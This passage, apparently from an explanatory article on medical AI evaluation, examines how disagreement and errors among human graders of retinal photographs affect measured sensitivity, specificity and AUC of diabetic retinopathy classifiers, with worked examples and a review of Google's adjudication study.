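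A review of the mismatches found that in early disease, the strong red colour of the standard photographs hid isolated haemorrhages that were easier to see in the wide pictures. In moderate disease, the wide pictures made the twisted vessels called IRMA harder to find. For this reason, 20 of 34 eyes graded moderate on the standard photographs were graded mild on the wide pictures. Duncan and colleagues add that a small round haemorrhage in a wide picture can be mistaken for a microaneurysm, and that lesions can fall into the gaps between standard fields.

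Graders can disagree more about photographs from cheaper cameras. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* compared three portable models with the same two primary graders. Their kappa for diabetic retinopathy was 0.62 with one camera and 0.41 with another, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a smartphone-based device (VistaView) for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, two graders had a kappa of 0.61 on smartphone-based images and 0.68 on images from a desktop camera. That difference could be chance, and a kappa of 0.68 still means considerable disagreement about good photographs.

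Some disagreements have several causes. Grzybowski and colleagues describe four patients whom the three specialists and a commercial screening program all graded differently. One patient's photographs showed small haemorrhages and microaneurysms among image artefacts. One specialist graded both eyes healthy, another mild and the third moderate, while the program graded them severe. After conferring, the specialists settled on mild, although haemorrhages normally make an eye moderate on the ICDR scale.

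Two of the other patients had scars from earlier laser treatment. The specialists had trouble with these cases mainly because they had no agreed rule for grading a treated eye, so sharper photographs would not have helped.

Graders usually lack information that an examining doctor has, such as the patient's blood pressure and medical history. Mild DR, damage from high blood pressure and damage from HIV can look alike in a single photograph. To test whether the missing information matters, Arunga, Morley and colleagues trained 20 medical graduates in Uganda for 40 hours, then had each of them label the same 50 photographs twice, once with patient data and once without (*Assessment of Clinical Metadata on the Accuracy of Retinal Fundus Image Labels*, 2024).

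The patient data made no significant difference. Sensitivity for referable DR was 92.8% with the data and 93.3% without, and specificity was 84.9% and 88.2%. The researchers had invented the data to fit each photograph's correct grade, which should have made the data unusually helpful. But 50 photographs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and data invented this way can't show what happens when a patient's history points to a different disease.

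### The same ranking, a different line

Graders can see the same signs and still disagree about whether they are severe enough for a diagnosis. The clearest evidence comes from retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal vessels in premature babies. An important criterion for treatment is "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. Doctors call milder changes "pre-plus".

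Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight experts to classify two sets of photographs. All had more than ten years' experience and had published on the disease. Weighted kappa ranged from 0 to 0.75 and averaged 0.30. The researchers then ranked the images from mildest to most severe by the experts' average classification. Each expert had their own consistent cut-off, so some diagnosed plus disease at a point in the ranking where others still saw pre-plus.

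In a companion paper with the same main title, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts first classify 34 images as normal, pre-plus or plus. Their mean weighted kappa was 0.27. The experts also compared images in pairs and chose the one with worse disease. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking for each expert with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players. The correlation between the experts' rankings averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.74. Kappa and correlation are different measures, so the two averages can't be compared directly, but the experts clearly agreed on how to order the images by severity even though they agreed little on the diagnosis.

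Suppose two experts rank ten images identically, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst six and the other in the worst four. They will disagree about the same two images, in the same direction, every time. This is grader bias, and more careful reading does not remove it.

Doctors also apply different cut-offs in hospital practice. Choi, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Plus Disease*, used software to score the vessels in photographs of 168 eyes that 11 doctors had diagnosed with plus disease. On a scale from 1 to 9, the scores ran from 1.1 to 9.0, with a median of 8.5. One doctor routinely made the diagnosis at lower severity than the others, and some doctors were inconsistent in their own diagnoses. The doctors had examined the babies directly, so a low score may sometimes mean the photograph or the software missed something.

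Relying on one reader can lower sensitivity for plus disease more than it lowers an overall score. In a telemedicine programme for premature babies, *Single grading vs double grading with adjudication* (2018) compared three trained readers' own grades with the final grades after a second reading and adjudication. For one reader, sensitivity for disease that warranted referral was 83% in both sets of grades, but sensitivity for plus disease alone was 23% in the reader's own grades and 35% in the final grades.

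Researchers in this field increasingly treat severity as continuous. *Does field of view matter?* had experts divide plus disease into three further levels, and *SmartPlus* describes software that gives a continuous score. DR is harder to treat this way because its early grades depend on which lesions are present. But a grader still has to decide how sure to be before calling a faint dot a microaneurysm. The ICDR criteria for severe disease include "definite" venous beading and "prominent" IRMA, and two graders can understand those words differently.

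### When one grader reads the same eye twice

Repeat readings help to separate grader bias from random slips, because a grader who slips will often give a different answer the next time. The University of Iowa's *Intergrader Reliability Statistics for COMS gradings* give kappas for agreement between two graders, and for each grader's agreement with their own earlier readings, on photographs from a trial on melanoma of the eye. Several of the lesions they graded also occur in diabetic retinopathy.

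| Lesion in the macula | Grader A, repeat reading | Grader B, repeat reading | A against B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microaneurysms | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Hard exudates | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Retinal haemorrhages | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Cotton wool spots | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

If the two graders differed only through random slips, their agreement with each other should fall roughly between their rates of self-agreement. It does for haemorrhages and cotton wool spots. For microaneurysms and hard exudates it is lower than either grader's self-agreement, which suggests that A and B also applied different standards. The gaps are not large, and with 148 repeat readings for grader A, some could be due to chance. Slips alone were common enough that if grader B labelled a dataset twice, the two sets of labels would differ on many microaneurysms.

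A grader's habits can also drift over the years. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* (Lorenzi, Braffett and colleagues, 2015) describes how a long-running diabetes study guards against this. At fixed intervals, graders at its reading centre reread a standard set of photographs without knowing the earlier grades. Because the photographs are the same each time, a rise or fall in the grades shows that the graders have changed.

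Training can remove part of the disagreement. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two retina specialists graded photographs of 50 eyes and met a senior specialist every week to settle their differences. After eight meetings, their kappa on the ICDR scale reached 0.91. They may have learned to see more lesions, or to use the senior specialist's thresholds between grades. If those thresholds are too high or too low, both graders now share the bias, and comparing their grades no longer reveals it.

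### Why kappas from different studies don't compare

Grzybowski and colleagues collected earlier studies of DR grading and found kappas from 0.22 to 0.91. These numbers do not rank the graders, because equally skilled graders can produce very different kappas. With two classes and no weights, the kappa formula reduces to

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each correctly classify 90% of referable eyes and 90% of non-referable eyes, and make their mistakes independently. They grade 1,000 eyes at a specialist clinic where 50% are referable, then 1,000 at a screening service where 10% are.

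| | Specialist clinic | Screening service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both call the eye referable | 410 | 90 |
| Both call it non-referable | 410 | 730 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 70.5% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The graders are equally good in both places and agree equally often. But at the screening service, each calls 82% of eyes non-referable, so they would often agree even if they assigned their grades at random. Kappa subtracts this larger chance agreement and falls to 0.39, while Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently, rises to 0.74. The 0.628 for Teoh and colleagues' specialists therefore can't be compared with a kappa from Poland.

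Weighting also changes kappa. One pair of graders in Nguyen and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.47 without weights and 0.72 with them, for the same grades. The weights vary between studies. In 2021, Domalpally and colleagues gave three-quarters credit for a one-step difference and none for anything larger, while quadratic weights on a five-step scale give fifteen-sixteenths credit for a one-step difference.

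Weighted kappa can be lower where exact agreement is higher. Duncan and colleagues' graders agreed exactly on 96% of standard image sets, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. They agreed exactly on only 85% of images of the same region from one of the wide-field cameras, but with a weighted kappa of 0.91. The few disagreements on standard images were all larger than two steps, while most of those on the wide-field images were a single step.

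Agreement also depends on the number of categories. In *Intra- and inter-rater agreement between an ophthalmologist and mid-level ophthalmic personnel*, a study from Nepal, two eye-care workers had a kappa of 0.63 for retinal haemorrhage and 0.33 for retinal disease overall. Merging categories can raise or lower kappa. For one study of 400 photographs, Grzybowski and colleagues list an overall kappa of 0.34 for severity and 0.28 for the simpler question of referral. Among the retinal specialists in that study, kappa rose from 0.58 for severity to 0.63 for referral.

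Some studies compare graders with one another, and others compare them with a final grade that those graders helped to decide. The most consistent of the three Polish specialists had a kappa of 0.78 against the final grades but averaged 0.40 against the other two specialists.

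## What a grader's errors do to a classifier's score

If a dataset has one grade per photograph, a classifier's sensitivity and specificity show how well it agrees with the grader. They show how well it detects disease only if the grader is always right. The difference between measured and true performance depends on how often the grader errs, how common the disease is, and whether the classifier errs on the same photographs as the grader. A perfect classifier can score lower than a poor one that shares the grader's errors.

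### One grader and 10,000 photographs

Suppose that 11.6% of 10,000 photographs show referable DR (moderate or worse), and that a grader recognises 74.4% of these and correctly clears 99.3% of the others. The prevalence matches Krause and colleagues' validation photographs, and the grader's accuracy matches the first readings of one of their retina specialists, with adjudicated grades taken as the truth.

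The grader correctly labels 863 of the 1,160 referable photographs (0.744 × 1,160) and wrongly labels 62 of the other 8,840 as referable (0.007 × 8,840).

| | Label: referable | Label: non-referable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly referable | 863 | 297 | 1,160 |
| Truly non-referable | 62 | 8,778 | 8,840 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 359 labels are wrong, or 3.6%. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 1,160 referable photographs. The grader labeled 925 photographs as referable, and the classifier would flag 863 of those, so its measured sensitivity would be 863/925, or 93.3%. Its measured specificity would be 8,778/9,075, or 96.7%. The 62 cases it would appear to miss and the 297 false alarms it would appear to raise are all the grader's errors.

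If the classifier also makes mistakes, the calculation needs an assumption about how they relate to the grader's. The simplest assumption is that the two are independent. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% then flags 90% of the referable photographs that the grader found and 90% of those that the grader missed. If its true specificity is 95%, it flags 5% of the non-referable photographs, whichever label the grader gave them.

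- Among the 925 photographs labelled referable, it flags 0.90 × 863 + 0.05 × 62 = 780. Its measured sensitivity is 84.3%.
- Among the 9,075 labelled non-referable, it clears 0.95 × 8,778 + 0.10 × 297 = 8,369. Its measured specificity is 92.2%.

In general, let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and g and h the grader's. Then

measured sensitivity = [p·g·Se + (1 − p)(1 − h)(1 − Sp)] / [p·g + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

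measured specificity = [(1 − p)·h·Sp + p(1 − g)(1 − Se)] / [(1 − p)·h + p(1 − g)].

Each denominator is the share of photographs that have the relevant label. Each numerator adds the share where the classifier and the grader are both right to the share where they are both wrong.

Gart and Buck (1966) derived these formulas for medical tests in general in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*. Sherwin (2022) derives them again step by step in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, and reports that Gart and Buck called the measured values "co-positivity" and "co-negativity". The names never caught on, though they make it clear that the values measure agreement between two imperfect tests.

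A shorter form shows where the loss comes from. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the labelled positives, here 62/925 or 6.7%, and b the share among the labelled negatives, here 297/9,075 or 3.3%. Then

measured sensitivity = Se − a(Se + Sp − 1)

measured specificity = Sp − b(Se + Sp − 1).

The quantity in brackets is Youden's index, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For the classifier above it is 0.85, so measured sensitivity drops by 0.067 × 0.85, or 5.7 points, and measured specificity by 2.8 points. A perfect classifier loses the full 6.7 and 3.3 points. Better classifiers lose more because wrong labels cause more of their correct answers to be counted as errors.

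If the grader's and classifier's errors are independent, label errors never raise the measured sensitivity or specificity of a classifier that does better than chance. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) prove this for sensitivity in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They add that, in practice, label errors leave measured sensitivity unchanged only if the reference has perfect specificity. The grader could miss half the referable cases without lowering measured sensitivity, as long as every photograph labelled referable really was.

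### The same correction for the AUC

When a classifier is scored against a grader's labels, its AUC is the probability that it scores a random photograph labelled referable above a random one labelled non-referable. In the example, there are four kinds of such pairs.

| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the photograph labelled referable scores higher |
|---|---:|---|
| One of each class, both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 90.26% | True AUC |
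| Two referable photographs | (1 − a)b = 3.05% | 1/2 |
| Two non-referable photographs | a(1 − b) = 6.47% | 1/2 |
| One of each class, both labels wrong | ab = 0.22% | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

For a true AUC of 0.986, the measured value is 0.9004 × 0.986 + 0.0498, or 0.938. A perfect classifier measures 0.950.

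Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues published this equation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), a study of whether training software to maximise the AUC on wrong labels also maximises it on correct ones. It does, because the measured AUC rises in a straight line with the true AUC as long as a + b is less than 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by another derivation.

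The better of two classifiers still gets the higher AUC on average, but the measured gap is smaller. With this grader, a true difference of 0.020 shrinks to 0.018. This result requires the grader's errors to be independent of each classifier's scores within each true class, so the photographs the grader mislabels must have the same distribution of scores as the rest.

### A few false positives among rare cases

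The grader's 297 missed cases lower the perfect classifier's measured specificity by 3.3 points, while the 62 false positives lower its measured sensitivity by 6.7 points. The false positives have a larger effect because they are counted among the few photographs labeled diseased, while the missed cases are counted among the many labeled healthy. The group labeled diseased gets even smaller as the disease becomes rarer. The next table changes only the prevalence and keeps the same grader and perfect classifier.

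| Truly referable | Wrong labels among labelled positives | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured AUC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 79.5% | 0.893 |
| 11.6% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 0.950 |
| 5% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 98.7% | 0.917 |
| 1% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 99.7% | 0.758 |

In the last row, 100 of 10,000 photographs are referable. The grader finds 74 of them and mislabels 69 healthy ones as referable, so nearly half the positive labels are wrong. A perfect classifier therefore appears to miss about half the disease, even though fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong.

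The Liberian camera study had 11 referable patients among 1,198. If its graders had wrongly referred four healthy people, a perfect classifier would have found only 11 of the 15 labelled cases, a sensitivity of 73%. If the graders had instead missed four of the 11 patients, the classifier's sensitivity would have stayed at 100% and its specificity would have dropped to 99.7%. The second mistake is far worse for patients but barely changes the scores.

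Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) pointed out that when the reference is imperfect, a test's measured sensitivity and specificity depend on how common the disease is, although doctors usually treat both as fixed properties of the test. The same software, checked by equally skilled graders, will have a lower measured sensitivity in a screening service, where disease is rarer, than in a specialist clinic. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that such distortions can be large even when the reference is very accurate. In his hypothetical example, which Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) repeat in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, a test with a sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%.

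At low prevalence, even independent errors can reverse a comparison based only on sensitivity. With the values in the 1% row, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% has a measured sensitivity of 47.1%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90% is worse on both counts, but its measured sensitivity is 50.4% because it flags ten times as many healthy photographs, some of which are wrongly labelled positive. Adding sensitivity and specificity restores the correct order. Menon and colleagues show that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only one with equal weights is linearly related to its true value for every pattern of random label errors.

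### Why more photographs don't help

Multiplying every count in the example by ten leaves every ratio the same. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect classifier's sensitivity would run from roughly 88% to 98% with 1,000 photographs, and from 92.8% to 93.8% with 100,000. The larger test set narrows the interval but does not correct the error, so both intervals exclude the true value of 100%.

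Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by simulation in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021). They drew 200 random datasets at each of several sample sizes, from 50 to 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 30%. In one scenario, the test and the reference each had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The formula predicts a measured sensitivity of 73.5% for that scenario, and the uncorrected sensitivity in the simulations was more than ten percentage points too low at every sample size.

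Random grader errors narrow the measured gap between two classifiers, but a larger test set makes that gap easier to detect because it reduces chance variation. To calculate the true values from the measured ones, researchers need to know how often the grader is wrong. They can estimate this by having a panel adjudicate a random sample of the labels.

In a cancer screening example from Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, a test on cell samples had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89% when compared with biopsies. An earlier study had estimated the biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cell test's sensitivity to 89% and its specificity to 96%, enough to change a doctor's opinion of the test.

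If the grader's error rates are unknown, repeat readings offer another way to correct the classifier's score. For studies in which experts must interpret both the new test and the reference, *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a correction from the experts' kappa.

All these calculations become fragile when disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, the 69 false positives come from a specificity of 99.3%, but a specificity of 99.0% would produce 99, and few studies measure specificity precisely enough to distinguish the two. In the simulations, the correction sometimes gave a sensitivity above 100% or below zero when prevalence was under 10%. It was also wrong when the test and the reference made related mistakes.

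### When the classifier and the grader make the same mistakes

Hawkins and colleagues call the assumption of independent errors "highly questionable" in most cases. It is doubtful for retinal photographs because software can learn a grader's habits from training labels, and because some photographs are hard for graders and software alike.

Suppose that software has learned to reproduce all 359 of the grader's mistakes. It agrees with every label, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100% and its AUC is 1. Its true sensitivity is the same as the grader's, 74.4%, so it misses about a quarter of the referable disease. A perfect classifier scores lower against the same labels, at 93.3% and 96.7%.

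Partial copying pays too. The table compares classifiers that make no mistakes except those they share with the grader.

| Share of the grader's mistakes repeated | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Half | 87.2% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| All | 74.4% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of score move in opposite directions throughout. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on these labels selects for the grader's mistakes.

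Shared errors also arise when the software was not trained on the grader's labels. Subtil and colleagues explain that tests that detect severe disease more easily than mild disease tend to miss the same patients. The classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% misses 116 of the 1,160 referable photographs. If its errors were independent of the grader's, about 30 of those 116 would be among the 297 that the grader missed. If all 116 are among the 297, because both miss the faintest lesions, the classifier finds every referable photograph that the grader found. Its measured sensitivity is then 93.6%, which is higher than its true sensitivity and slightly higher than the perfect classifier's measured sensitivity.

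If this classifier's errors were independent of the grader's, the two would share 30 misses, and the classifier's measured sensitivity would be 5.7 points too low, equivalent to 53 of the 925 labelled positives. Each additional shared miss reduces that shortfall by one positive, so the measured sensitivity becomes too high once the grader shares 83 of the classifier's 116 misses.

If the classifier's misses instead all fell on photographs that the grader got right, its measured sensitivity would fall to 81.1%. That could happen if the classifier recognised lesions that the grader tends to overlook but missed others that the grader sees. With both true error rates fixed, measured sensitivity can therefore range from 81% to 94%, depending only on which photographs the classifier and the grader get wrong.

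Krause and colleagues' results allow a test of independence on real data, because they scored the same classifier against adjudicated grades and against the majority vote of the three specialists before discussion. By the adjudicated standard, 10 of the 195 positive majority labels and 25 of the 1,618 negative ones were wrong. The classifier's AUC was 0.986 on both sets of labels. If the errors had been independent of its scores, its AUC on the majority labels should have dropped to 0.954, and even a classifier that matched the adjudicated grades perfectly should have reached only 0.967.

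The classifier can't simply have copied the specialists, because it had learned mostly from other people's grades. The difficulty of the photographs explains the result better. If the 35 photographs were borderline, the classifier probably gave them middling scores, above most healthy eyes and below most diseased ones, so either label would have little effect on its measured performance. Two earlier versions of the software scored 0.010 and 0.018 higher on the majority labels than on the adjudicated ones. With only 35 changed labels, the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but the independence formula clearly overstated the harm.

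Without further evidence, the formula is therefore a poor way to correct published scores. For the classifier that copies all the grader's mistakes, it gives a sensitivity of 107%, which is clearly wrong. For the classifier that misses only cases the grader also missed, it gives 100.1%. A researcher could easily attribute the extra 0.1 percentage points to chance and report near-perfect sensitivity for software that misses one case in ten.

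### A grader who draws the line elsewhere

Grader bias affects scores differently from random slips, even when the number of wrong labels is the same. The experts on retinopathy of prematurity agreed well on which eyes were worse but applied different cut-offs. Suppose the grader in the example does the same with DR, making no slips and no false positives but setting the referral threshold too high. The grader then labels the 297 mildest referable photographs as non-referable.

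A classifier that ranks every eye in the correct order of severity still has a measured AUC of 1.000, because all 863 labelled positives score above all 9,137 labelled negatives. If the 297 misses had been scattered at random among the referable photographs, the AUC would have been 0.984. A high AUC therefore cannot show that the grader set the referral threshold correctly.

The grader's errors can lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. At the correct threshold, the classifier has a measured sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 96.7%, with 297 apparent false alarms. Raising the threshold can remove all of these without lowering the measured sensitivity. The classifier then scores 100% on both measures but misses 26% of the referable disease. Adjusting the threshold in this way would be ordinary practice.

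Random errors and grader bias also need different remedies. If three graders with the example's error rates read every photograph and err at random, their majority vote misses 16% of referable cases instead of 26%, and nearly all the false positives disappear. A perfect classifier's measured sensitivity is then 99.9%. But if all three share a threshold that is too high, their majority vote will contain the same 297 errors.

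Graders on real panels share some of their errors, but not all. Each of Google's three specialists had a specificity of about 99%, and so did their majority vote. If their false positives had been independent, the vote would have removed almost all of them, so the specialists must often have misread the same photographs.

Some specialists on the same panel used a different cut-off for macular oedema when grading alone. The panel's rule was to refer a patient with hard exudates within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the fovea, but these specialists used two. Krause and colleagues had the affected photographs reassessed and excluded the specialists' independent oedema grades from their later analyses. Only 79 of the 1,813 photographs had referable oedema by the stricter rule, so even a modest number of extra positives would have lowered every classifier's measured sensitivity.

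### Whether grader agreement caps accuracy

Software can score higher than experts agree with one another, because a classifier that copies the grader, errors included, scores 100%. A classifier that is always right about the disease scores lower, since it is marked wrong wherever the grader made an error. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancer images, points out that with 20% label noise, a perfect classifier would reach an accuracy of only 80%. The same reasoning gives the perfect classifier 96.4% in the worked example.

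The limit holds for every classifier only if nothing in the image helps predict when the grader will be wrong. Pohjonen and colleagues created this condition by randomly flipping some of the labels on prostate tissue images whose original labels were very clean. They then estimated the noise from how far a network fell short of fitting its own training labels. After flips of 5%, 10% and 20%, the estimates were 5.5%, 10.2% and 20.2%. The network could not learn the random flips, at least with training methods that discourage memorising. The researchers warn that if a network does memorise, the estimate will be too low. The method would also miss a pathologist's consistent errors, because the network would learn them.

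Agreement between graders is the wrong measure of the limit that a grader's errors place on a classifier's score. Two graders who are each right about 90% of photographs, with independent errors on a yes-or-no question, agree on 82%. A perfect classifier would match either of them on 90%. Agreement is lower because both graders' mistakes reduce it.

In the Bangladeshi collection, duplicate photographs with conflicting grades limit the score any classifier can reach, but such limits are rare. When each photograph has a single grade, a high score is always possible in principle, so interpreting one requires knowing how the classifier reached it.

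### The APTOS scores above 97%

Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* and found that at least 15 used APTOS 2019, a dataset of 3,662 public photographs. They consider accuracies above 97% on this dataset suspicious and attribute them to its small size and uneven mix of grades.

Their results table contains two tasks that are easy to confuse. Four of its APTOS results are for a yes-or-no question, with accuracies from 93% to 98%. Ten are for all five grades. Of these, six are between 82% and 86%, one is 93%, and three are 97% or 98%.

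Classifiers score high on the yes-or-no question largely because its two classes are easy to tell apart. Graders agree best about healthy eyes, and most severe disease is obvious, so merging the difficult middle grades leaves fewer photographs that are hard to classify. In the two studies in the table that reported both tasks on APTOS, classifiers scored 97% on the yes-or-no question but 82% and 83% on five grades. A score of 97% on two classes is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

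An uneven mix of grades can also inflate accuracy on a five-grade scale. In the Kaggle EyePACS training set, software that called every eye healthy would be right 73% of the time. But every study of APTOS uses the same mix of grades, so the mix doesn't explain why three methods reached 97% accuracy or more while six stayed at 86% or below.

The same difficulty applies to the explanation that a classifier learned its graders' habits. Doing so could lift its score above the level that random label errors would allow, and it would lose the benefit when tested on another group's labels. Chopra and colleagues cite a method with 98% on APTOS and about 80% on the Chinese dataset DDR, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the other methods were trained on the same graders' labels and could have learned the same habits. The drop on DDR could also come from differences in cameras, patients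 or grading rules.

Overfitting in its usual sense lowers test scores, because a network that has memorised its training photographs does worse on new ones. But it can raise a published score if the developers tried many versions and reported the one that did best on the test photographs. With so few photographs in the rarer grades, that choice could add several points, though it would have to add more than ten to explain the gap between the two groups of results.

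Leakage can do that more easily. It occurs when information about the test photographs reaches the classifier during training, for instance when a photograph of one of a patient's eyes is in the training set and a photograph of the other is in the test set. The two eyes often have similar disease and are usually photographed with the same camera, and the same person may have graded both. Chopra and colleagues suspect that some APTOS studies benefited from this. The effect is stronger if altered copies of a test photograph end up in the training set, because the classifier can then reproduce the photograph's label whether or not it is correct.

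Leakage or some other fault in the testing most likely explains the five-grade results, because such faults can differ between studies that use the same labels. The evidence is circumstantial, since the review did not rerun the methods. Researchers could settle the question by rerunning them with both eyes of each patient in the same set, either training or test, and having specialists adjudicate the test photographs. A drop in scores after the new split would show that leakage had inflated them. If the scores stayed at 97% on the original labels but fell on the adjudicated ones, the software had learned the graders' mistakes.

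## Three retina specialists settle their disagreements: Google's adjudication study

Krause and colleagues at Google used the most direct way to see how label errors affect a score: they changed only the labels and kept the software and photographs the same. Three retina specialists graded a set of test photographs, first alone and then in discussion. The researchers scored three versions of Google's algorithm against the majority vote of the specialists' individual grades, then against the grades they settled on in discussion.

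EyePACS clinics took the 1,958 test photographs between May and October 2015. They came from just under 1,000 people, none of whom appeared in the training data. The researchers left out 145 photographs that were not fully gradable, which probably made the graders look more consistent than they would be in a clinic. By the adjudicated grades, 1,478 of the remaining 1,813 show no DR, 125 show mild disease, 144 moderate, 50 severe and 16 proliferative. Referable DR here means moderate or worse, which covers 210 photographs (11.6%).

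### What each specialist missed alone

Three US-certified general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but took no part in the discussion. The table compares each grader's grades with the adjudicated ones. Sensitivity and specificity are for referable DR, and quadratic-weighted kappa is for all five grades.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist A | 0.82 | 74.6% | 99.1% |
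| Specialist B | 0.80 | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 0.91 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.91 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 0.84 | 75.2% | 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 0.80 | 74.9% | 97.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 0.82 | 76.4% | 97.5% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Specialists A and B each missed about a quarter of the referable photographs, even though they were grading clear pictures for a study. They rarely raised false alarms. Specialist B, for example, missed about 54 referable photographs and wrongly referred about 11 others.

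The general ophthalmologists were as sensitive as specialists A and B, even though the specialists had helped set the standard. On this evidence, a retina specialist reading alone finds little more referable disease than a general ophthalmologist does. Krause and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Abràmoff and colleagues, in which three retina specialists had sensitivities of 71% to 91% against their own adjudicated grades. That study also counted macular oedema as referable.

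The specialists' majority vote missed 11.9% of cases, less than half the share that A or B missed alone. The majority vote of all six graders found 178 of the 210 referable photographs, fewer than the 185 found by the three specialists' majority. In the six-grader vote, an ophthalmologist who overlooked a haemorrhage counted as much as a specialist who saw it. The comparison also favours the specialists' vote because the same specialists set the standard.

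### Which grades the discussion changed

The next table sets the specialists' majority grades, from before the discussion, against the adjudicated ones.

| Majority grade | Adjudicated: none | Adjudicated: mild | Adjudicated: moderate | Adjudicated: severe | Adjudicated: proliferative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,469 | 58 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 4 | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 118 | 13 | 0 |
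| Severe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The discussion changed 113 grades (6.2%), raising 97 and lowering 16. More than half of the changes were from no DR to mild. The majority vote had correctly graded only 62 of the 125 photographs with mild DR.

Only 35 changes crossed the referral threshold, with 25 photographs becoming referable and 10 becoming non-referable. The majority vote had graded 22 of the 25 as having no disease and only three as mild, so most of these changes did not come from disagreement over whether a single dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

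Discussion may raise grades more often than it lowers them because a grader can point to a faint lesion but not to the absence of one. The higher grade is a correction if the lesion is real, but a new error if one specialist persuaded the others to accept a speck of dust as a lesion. The specialists reported that discussion was critical for correcting mistakes caused by artefacts, so they did reject some specks.

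### Why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel

The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed each one and recorded the likely reason for the difference, so these reasons reflect one person's judgment.

| Likely reason | Photographs | Ophthalmologists too low | Ophthalmologists too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
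| Missed microaneurysm | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or something else | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other reasons | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms made the ophthalmologists grade too low, and artefacts usually made them grade too high. When they confused haemorrhages with microaneurysms, they graded too high about as often as too low.

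Missing a microaneurysm, the most common reason for disagreement, matters least for referral because it usually changes the grade from mild disease to none, and neither grade is referable. Failing to recognise a haemorrhage is more serious. In 11 of the 19 disputes over whether a lesion was a haemorrhage, the ophthalmologists' grade was two steps too low, the difference between no disease and moderate disease. About a third of all the disagreements put a photograph on the wrong side of the referral threshold.

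### Three versions of the algorithm, two sets of labels

The oldest version of the algorithm follows the design and training data that Google published in 2016 and takes photographs at 299 by 299 pixels. The second version differs only in its input resolution, 779 by 779. The newest keeps the higher resolution and adds several changes at once: a much larger training set, a newer network design, separate outputs for the five grades, a longer search for good settings, and the combined predictions of ten networks. The table gives each version's AUC for referable DR.

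| Version | AUC, majority grades | AUC, adjudicated grades |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oldest | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Oldest, at higher resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Newest | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Total gain | 0.034 | 0.044 |

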